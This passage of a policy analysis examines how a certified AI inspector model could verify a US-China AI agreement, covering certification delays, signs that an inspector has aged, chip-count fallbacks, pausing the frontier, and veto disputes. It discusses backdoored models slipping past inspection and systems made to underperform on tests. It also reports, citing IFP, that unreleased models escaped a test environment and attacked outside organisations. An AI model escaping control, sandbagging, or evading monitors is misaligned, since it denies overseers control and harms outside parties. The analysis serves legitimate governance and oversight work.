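| Approved container | None in the middle schedule, up to 6 months in the slow one | A later model may not fit, or may work badly in it | Researchers have built one for small models |
| Predetermined change plan | 2 to 5 months | A broad plan could let in a backdoor | The FDA uses such plans, but rival states have never agreed on one |
| Provisional approval | 8 months | A model with an undiscovered backdoor does all its inspections before authentication ends | Used for encryption products, and needs only a political decision |
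| Paired national inspectors | 3 months for the first pair, 9 for later ones | A rival's computer reads the host's weights | A working paper, with many of the parts on sale |
| AI testing | 6 months | Both sides may put too much faith in a clean report | AI can read regulatory files, but its ability to find backdoors is unproven |

A container, or a change plan that only speeds up approval, would still leave the lag above eight months. Provisional approval would leave four months of service, AI testing would leave two, and the more generous change plan would leave one. With paired inspectors, the first pair would miss the limit, but each later pair would have five months of service.

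The parties could combine methods, but the total time saved may be less than the sum of the separate savings, because two methods may shorten the same step. A change plan with AI testing would need one month for accuracy tests, two for authentication and one for approval, a lag of four months. Paired inspectors with AI testing could get later models into service after about a month, which leaves seven months of use. That is the shortest lag of any combination here, but it requires each state to admit the other's computer to the room where it keeps its best model.

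## What to do when the certified model no longer covers the frontier

However fast certification becomes, the parties will sometimes have no approved inspector that can handle the newest systems. A successor might fail its tests, a government might delay its approval, or a developer might make a sudden advance. The parties need a way to notice when they have no adequate inspector, and they should agree in advance on what to do then.

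### Signs that an inspector has aged

Ability scores show how far the frontier has moved, but not whether the inspector has begun to miss violations. The parties could check this directly by planting violations, comparing the inspector with newer models, and having people review its verdicts. Nobody has tried any of this on an inspector model, so the methods and numbers here are proposals.

The clearest sign that the inspector no longer covers the frontier is that it misses planted violations. To test for this, each state could hide harmless knowledge in 30 sample systems every month and have the inspector examine them. The samples have to be new and built from current models, because a frozen inspector's score on old samples wouldn't change.

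Each state could run its samples in its own building, on a sealed computer that both sides trust, so neither would have to hand over its newest models. The computer would release only the number of violations missed. A state might submit samples with nothing hidden in them to make the inspector look worse than it is, so each sample could come with a question that brings out the hidden knowledge. The computer would try that question after the inspector had given its verdict. A state could still make its samples unfairly easy or hard, so counting each state's samples separately would help.

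Suppose the agreement allows a 5% miss rate. An inspector at that limit would miss seven or more of the 60 samples in about 3% of months, compared with about 82% if its miss rate had risen to 15%. Seven misses in a month would therefore be a reasonable trigger for action.

Under this rule, the inspector stays in use when the evidence is unclear. If the parties instead required fresh proof every month that the miss rate was below 5%, they would have to retire the inspector after a single miss. Even an inspector with a true miss rate of 1% would fail that monthly test 45% of the time.

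Another sign is that newer models find faults the inspector missed. Each state could run its newest model, inside the sealed room, on systems the inspector has already examined. A finding would count only if it came with a test that others could repeat. The host would learn what the fault was, and the other state would learn only that a fault was confirmed. If the newer models confirm 20 faults and the inspector had caught 16 of them, its catch rate is about 80%. The true rate is probably lower, because AI models tend to miss the same things. One serious confirmed fault that the inspector missed should be enough to suspend it from that kind of task, since a developer that has found a way past a frozen model can use it again.

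Human inspectors may also begin to overrule the model more often. A panel from both states could recheck a random selection of verdicts and publish only the number overturned, counting a verdict as overturned only when members from both states agreed. The selection has to be random because a panel that saw only doubtful cases would miss violations that an outdated model passes with confidence. With perhaps 50 systems to inspect each year, the panel would have few verdicts to recheck, so two overturned in three months should lead to extra planted tests rather than the model's immediate retirement.

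### Keeping the old model for work it still does well

An inspector that can no longer find hidden abilities may still be able to compare logs with declarations, so the parties could give each task its own expiry date instead of retiring the whole model.

The parties could also keep using the certified inspector on weaker systems. Developers release many small models, and an inspector that can't assess a new flagship may still be able to assess those. But a developer could make a strong system underperform on ability tests so that it appears to fall within the inspector's range. It would be safer to set the range by the amount of computation used in training, which the parties can check against chip records.

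The inspector's "fail" verdicts would also remain useful whenever they came with a test that others could repeat, and only its "pass" verdicts become less reliable as the inspector ages.

This option costs little, but it leaves the most capable systems without an inspector.

### Falling back on people and chip counts

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafts a treaty that relies mainly on people and physical checks. The treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building AI far more capable than humans, possibly for decades, which is a much larger goal than running an inspector. But its checks don't need a certified AI model, so the parties to an inspector agreement could use them as a fallback.

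The draft treaty gives countries 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared sites. They would list the chips in a register, update it at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any. American and Chinese officials could interview AI researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. If the treaty's council called for an inspection of a suspected site, the host country would have to open it within 24 hours. Each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year.

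Monitoring on this scale has precedent. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites around the world.

Chip counts go out of date slowly, because better models don't make chips harder to count. But chip counts can't show what a finished model can do. Human experts could test for that, though this would put secrets at risk and experts do poorly against deceptive models.

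Newer equipment could make physical checks more informative. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes equipment that might confirm, for example, that a set of chips is running models rather than training them, or that the model they are running has already passed certain tests, without revealing a developer's weights, training data or test questions. Amodo has an interest in promoting the idea because it is a hardware firm building a pilot. That pilot uses a single rack of Nvidia chips, which is far short of monitoring a country's data centres.

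The parties would have to set all this up before they needed it. If they waited until the inspector was becoming outdated, the 120 days for registering chips would use up half of an eight-month certification cycle.

### Making the frontier wait

The parties could instead agree to ban training or deploying any system beyond the inspector's certified range until they have approved a new inspector. The speed of certification would then limit the speed of AI development.

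The earlier formula gave the longest service life for a given rate of frontier growth. Solved for growth instead, it gives the fastest pace at which an inspector can still cover the frontier:

*g* ≤ (*T* − *s*) ÷ (*L* + *R*)

As before, *T* is the tolerated gap, *s* the starting gap, *L* the certification lag and *R* the service life. In the table, we assume that *T* is 10 ECI points and *s* is zero.

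| Certification lag | Service life | Fastest permitted growth | Compared with 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 20 points a year | No need to wait |
| 6 months | 2 months | 15 points a year | No need to wait |
| 12 months | 2 months | 8.6 points a year | 43% slower |
| 12 months | 12 months | 5 points a year | One third of the pace |
| 36 months | 12 months | 2.5 points a year | One sixth of the pace |

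If certification is fast, the rule rarely takes effect. With a one-year lag and yearly renewal, the horizon of the best permitted systems would double about once a year instead of three times, by Naam's rule of thumb. This slowdown would give developers a strong interest in faster certification, whereas without the rule they lose nothing when certification is slow. Provisional approval would shorten the wait further, but it would mean using a model whose testing isn't finished.

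Growth would probably come in steps. Developers would keep collecting chips and ideas while they waited for each approval, and could jump to the new limit soon after it came. The inspector would then spend most of its service life near the top of its certified range.

The rule has to cover training as well as deployment. If only deployment had to wait, companies would keep building stronger systems for internal use, and the frontier would grow as fast as before. Unreleased systems can also do harm. The think tank IFP recounts how unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside organisations.

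Nobody can reliably predict how capable a model will be before training it, so Scher and colleagues limit the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Their draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

In return, the wait makes checking easier, because the parties only have to work out whether anyone is training a new system, not whether that system is dangerous. Scher and colleagues consider this much easier than checking that an existing AI isn't doing dangerous work. Where even these checks can't give enough assurance, their draft requires operators to switch the chips off.

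### Proposals to pace AI development

The idea of slowing the frontier gained support in 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". IFP lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among those who have said they would support managing the pace.

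IFP finds the word "pacing" vague and suggests a conditional version. Experts would identify which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to move staff and computing power to safety research or to new uses of existing AI. Under this plan, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes that developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous abilities. Under an inspector regime, developers would need to pause earlier, when the test itself is no longer good enough to trust. Otherwise, an outdated inspector that passed everything would never cause a pause.

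None of these proposals mentions an inspector model, but they could use its tolerated gap as a threshold. Waiting until an approved inspector can examine the system is an easier rule to apply than waiting until the system is safe, and it gives the pause a clear end.

### Objections to waiting, and replies

The most obvious objection to waiting is that a secret violator won't wait. If honest developers' models improve by 8.6 points a year and a hidden project's model keeps improving by 15, the hidden project gains more than six points on them every year, so the advantage from cheating grows with the length of the wait.

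Scher and colleagues reply that frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. They think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect one with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Whistleblowers and interviews could help find smaller sites.

They calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to carry out 10²⁴ operations. At the same efficiency, 1,000 H100s would take about 12 days and could do about 30 times as much in a year. A hidden project of that size would probably be too small to overtake the leading companies, but it could break the draft's limit many times over.

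Hidden projects are a problem with or without a wait, since nobody submits a secret system for inspection. Waiting increases the reward for cheating, but it also makes cheating easier to recognise, because any large training run without approval is a violation.

Algorithms also keep improving when computing is limited. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations could match today's DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months. The largest cluster that countries could safely leave unmonitored would shrink from 16 H100s to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years.

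One proposal is to restrict research on general-purpose AI methods and require the larger permitted training runs to use only approved techniques. Its proponents admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, and a ban would be hard to enforce on people working with ordinary computers.

For a wait of a year or less, the parties might use a margin instead. They could set the limit at a third of the computation it takes today to train a system at the edge of the inspector's range. At the average rate of progress, developers would reach that edge just as the successor arrived. But progress is uneven. Scher and colleagues report that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold, which is about two years of average progress at once.

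The side that is ahead also loses more by waiting. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A year-long joint wait would also let China catch up, provided it could reach the inspector's limit within that time. They accept that their agreement gives up the American lead, and argue that the danger justifies this. IFP, by contrast, wants tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment to extend the lead, which would give the United States more time and leverage to manage the risks.

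The leader could recover some of its loss by working on products during the wait, where it would start with better systems and more chips. But this wouldn't satisfy a government that values the lead mainly for military reasons. The leader's loss is probably the hardest objection to answer.

The wait would also delay benefits to everyone else, such as new medicines and economic growth. IFP replies that companies could spread the benefits of existing systems more widely in the meantime. This would make up for some of the delay, though not for discoveries that need a more capable model.

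### What the governments say

The US government currently opposes binding limits. At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November 2026, Trump rejected global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's call for safety coordination, which Global Times reported, was much more general than a proposal to limit training.

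US officials prefer modest exchanges, such as sharing testing practices, which Bessent expects to happen. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent wants no illusions about the two countries' differences, and that Trump said in September he was reluctant to create new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations currently allow. He adds that China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, says that even an incident-reporting system would need new rules in both countries and an agreed threshold for notifying the other side.

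The two governments have not yet agreed on when to report an accident, so they are a long way from agreeing on when to stop training. IFP suggests using the existing dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of checking compliance. The two countries could then at least work out the details of a wait before they had to decide whether to adopt one.

### Refusing to renew

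Any rule that requires both parties to approve a successor model lets either one block it. The United States held up Russia's Open Skies camera for 13 days without giving a reason, and a party could gain far more by refusing to approve an inspector model.

A party with something to hide might refuse to approve the successor model so that inspections miss what it is hiding. It could keep asking for more backdoor tests on the successor while the old model continued to pass the party's own systems.

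If frontier development has to pause until a new inspector is approved, a party that is behind might withhold approval to hold back its rival. Suppose it trails by six months, or 7.5 points at the current pace, and the leader has reached the inspector's limit. The follower could catch up by delaying approval for six months. It would then be at the same limit and lose as much from further delay as the leader, unless it had a secret project. Its incentive to stall is therefore strong at first and probably fades as it catches up.

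MIRI's draft lets American and Chinese inspectors each withhold approval for a training run above the lower threshold, so either country could abuse this power to slow the other's permitted research.

### What should happen if the parties don't agree

The parties can reduce the value of a refusal by deciding in advance what follows from it.

| If the parties don't agree | Whom the rule favours | How a party could abuse it |
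|---|---|---|
| The old certificate continues and development goes on | The leader, and anyone whose violations the old model misses | Delay the successor |
| The certificate lapses and development goes on | Anyone planning a violation | Refuse renewal to end inspections |
| The certificate lapses and the frontier waits | The follower, and anyone with a secret project | Refuse renewal until the leader's advantage is gone |
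| An arbiter decides | The side with better evidence, if the arbiter is neutral | Block the arbiter's appointment or ignore the ruling |

Letting the certificate lapse while development continues is the worst of these options, because the party with the most to hide can end inspections by doing nothing. Keeping the old certificate in force is safer for comparing logs and inspecting weak systems, but dangerous at the frontier, where a false "pass" is most likely.

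An arbiter could settle disputes faster than the two governments could, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let an outsider decide what it may build. They might accept an arbiter with a narrower job, such as ruling on whether a successor passed the tests both sides had agreed on.

Scher and colleagues offer a possible compromise in their draft treaty. The council can change the rules only by consensus, so disagreement leaves the old rules in place. But the head of the treaty's technical body can make urgent changes to some limits immediately. These changes last 30 days, after which they need the council's approval.

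The parties could adapt this for an inspector. The old certificate would stay valid for tasks the model still did well, and systems beyond its range would wait until a successor was approved. If one party refused a successor that had passed the agreed tests, it would have 30 days to demonstrate a reproducible fault. If it failed to do so, the arbiter could approve the successor provisionally.

This would stop most delays, but it would be unfair to a party that honestly suspected a backdoor and couldn't find it. That party could ask to run its own inspector alongside the disputed one, and the system would not be released until both inspectors had examined it. The host would then have to allow its rival's model into the sealed room, which it might find harder to accept than the delay.

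A party can also leave the agreement. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must give up its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, and point out that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty despite the sanctions that followed. At the current pace, an inspector frozen on the day a country gave notice would be out of date four months before the country left. All parties, including the departing country, would therefore need to keep approving successor models until it left.
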